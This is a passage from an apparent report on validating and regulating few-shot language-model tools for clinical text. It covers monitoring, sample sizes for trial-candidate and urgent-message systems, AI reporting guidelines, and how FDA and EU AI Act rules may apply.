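Staff should measure an outcome they care about, not just whether people like the tool. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers changed their test orders after advice from a language model and preferred the notes it had helped with. But the workers got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

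After launch, the hospital monitors for drift and retests the system whenever anything on the frozen list changes. *Evidence sufficiency assessment* also says that certification on old records can't replace monitoring after launch. Retesting a new model on stored, labelled notes takes little work, but the team should add some recent notes each time.

Someone must have the authority to switch the system off, and staff must still know how to do the work without it. A vendor may retire the model before the hospital has finished testing its replacement.

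### Two uses with different burdens

The same steps can take a week or most of a year, depending on what happens when the system is wrong. Consider a system that suggests candidates for a clinical trial, with staff checking each one, and a system that picks out urgent messages from patients, with nobody checking the rest for several days:

| | Trial candidates, with review | Urgent messages, without review |
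|---|---|---|
| A miss | The study loses a possible participant | A patient with chest pain waits for days |
| A false alarm | Someone reads a chart for nothing | A nurse reads a routine message early |
| Local test | About 50 eligible patients | At least 300 urgent messages |
| Silent trial | A few days, mainly to check the software | Weeks, with a clinician reading every message |
| Launch | All at once, while counting enrolments | Randomised, with a safety committee |
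| Reason to stop | Staff save no time, or some groups are rarely suggested | Any missed emergency without a cause the team can fix |

For a system that finds trial candidates, testing on 50 eligible patients would be enough to spot a bad one. If the system found 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 0.79 to 0.96. If one patient in five is eligible, as in RECTIFIER's trial, the team would need about 250 charts to find 50 eligible patients. Performance across patient groups still matters, because a system that misses patients whose notes mention an interpreter would deny them a chance to take part and make the study less representative.

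It is much harder to test whether a system catches urgent messages. If a clinic gets 500 messages a day and 2% are urgent, a system with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss about one urgent message a day. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of urgent messages, the clinic could require no misses in 300 of them, which means labelling about 15,000 messages. A system that misses one in 200 would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A system that passed could still miss 1% of urgent messages, or about 37 a year.

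It would be easier to change how the system is used. If a nurse still reads every message the same day and the system only decides the order, a message it misses is delayed by a few hours instead of several days. Patients could then be better off than with no system, even at a sensitivity of 0.90. Keeping a person in the process reduces the evidence needed only if that person really reads the messages the system didn't flag, so the clinic would need to check that nurses don't start skimming them.

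### What authors have to report

A hospital that relies on published studies needs to know exactly what the researchers tested. Three reporting guidelines give authors checklists for different stages, but a study can satisfy every item and still have poor results or a weak design.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies that develop, adjust or evaluate language models. Authors should report the model's name and version, the dates of the oldest and newest text, how they labelled the data, and settings such as temperature. If they used prompts, they should also describe how they designed and selected the prompts and what data they used to do so.

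These items implicitly cover few-shot examples, since the guideline's glossary includes "prompting with examples" under prompt engineering. But none specifically requires authors to give the number of examples, print them, state their order, or report how many other sets they tried. An author could write "we developed the prompt on ten notes from the training set" and arguably comply. The omission would be easy to fix, since TRIPOD-LLM is a living document that its panel plans to review every three months.

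DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues (2022) developed with 151 experts, is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale tests of decision support systems in live care. Of its 27 items, 17 are specific to AI and ten are general, according to the version printed in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*. Authors have to describe the intended patients and users, how the system will fit into care, and what effect it should have on patients, which is close to the statement of use above. The guideline predates ChatGPT, so hospitals shouldn't rely on it to get details about prompts.

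*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. They include the version of the algorithm, how the researchers selected and handled the input data, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of errors. None mentions prompts or examples. However, the original checklist requires enough detail for others to replicate the intervention, which for a few-shot system should mean the whole prompt. According to the explanation of one CONSORT-AI item, researchers should also describe any changes to the algorithm at each site, so they should report it if every hospital wrote its own examples.

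Authors don't always follow reporting guidelines. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for AI trials, and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. But trial reports often omitted items such as the algorithm version, which a hospital needs to buy or retest the same system. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

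For a few-shot study, authors should also report how many labels they used in total for any purpose, how they chose the examples, how many prompts and sets of examples they tried, and how much the scores varied. Privacy rules may prevent them from publishing the real notes in a prompt. They could publish invented notes instead, but they should also report the score with those notes, because changing the examples changes the prompt.

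### The law in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software, including software for the administration of a health care facility. It also excludes clinical decision support that meets all four of these criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain for the FDA:

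1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries.
3. It gives recommendations to health care professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

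The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed unnecessary conditions. The agency reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction. In September, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page still listed the January guidance as final. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't legally binding.

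Software that recommends one specific option still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Most clinical text systems meet the first two criteria, because notes and written reports count as medical information, but they still have to meet the other two. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, includes the example of software that reads a radiologist's findings and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient. The FDA counts this software as a device because the decision is urgent and nobody has time to check the reasoning. It also counts software that analyses patient information and raises an alert for sepsis as a device, so the San Diego system would probably be one.

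The documents don't discuss few-shot systems by name, but the likely results for the uses in this report are:

- Software that reports sepsis quality measures to the government probably falls outside, as administrative support.
- A list of candidates for a clinical trial probably falls outside too, if its purpose is recruitment and not treatment.
- The palliative care list could fall outside if the nurse has time to check it and can see the passage behind each flag.
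- Software that flags urgent messages is probably a device, because its purpose is to speed up time-critical decisions.
- Advice that goes directly to patients doesn't qualify for the decision support exclusion, which covers only software for professionals.

Whether the palliative care list counts as a device depends partly on what the software discloses. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads medical records and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The use isn't urgent, but the software is still a device because it doesn't disclose which information it considered, enough about its development and validation data, or what drove each recommendation. A few-shot system that prints only "advanced cancer: yes" would have the same problem. Quoting "liver mets on CT" from the record beside the flag would help, as would giving the nurses a plain description of the local test and its results.

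### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Clinical text software can be high-risk either because it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs assessment by an outside body, or because it has a use listed in the Act, such as triaging patients in emergency health care.

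These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

Software that only compiles quality statistics or finds candidates for research is probably not high-risk, if nobody uses it to diagnose or treat the patients. The classification of the palliative care list is less certain than in the United States, because EU device rules lack the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a professional can review, and software that informs treatment decisions usually needs outside assessment. Software that flags urgent messages could be high-risk both as emergency triage and as a medical device.
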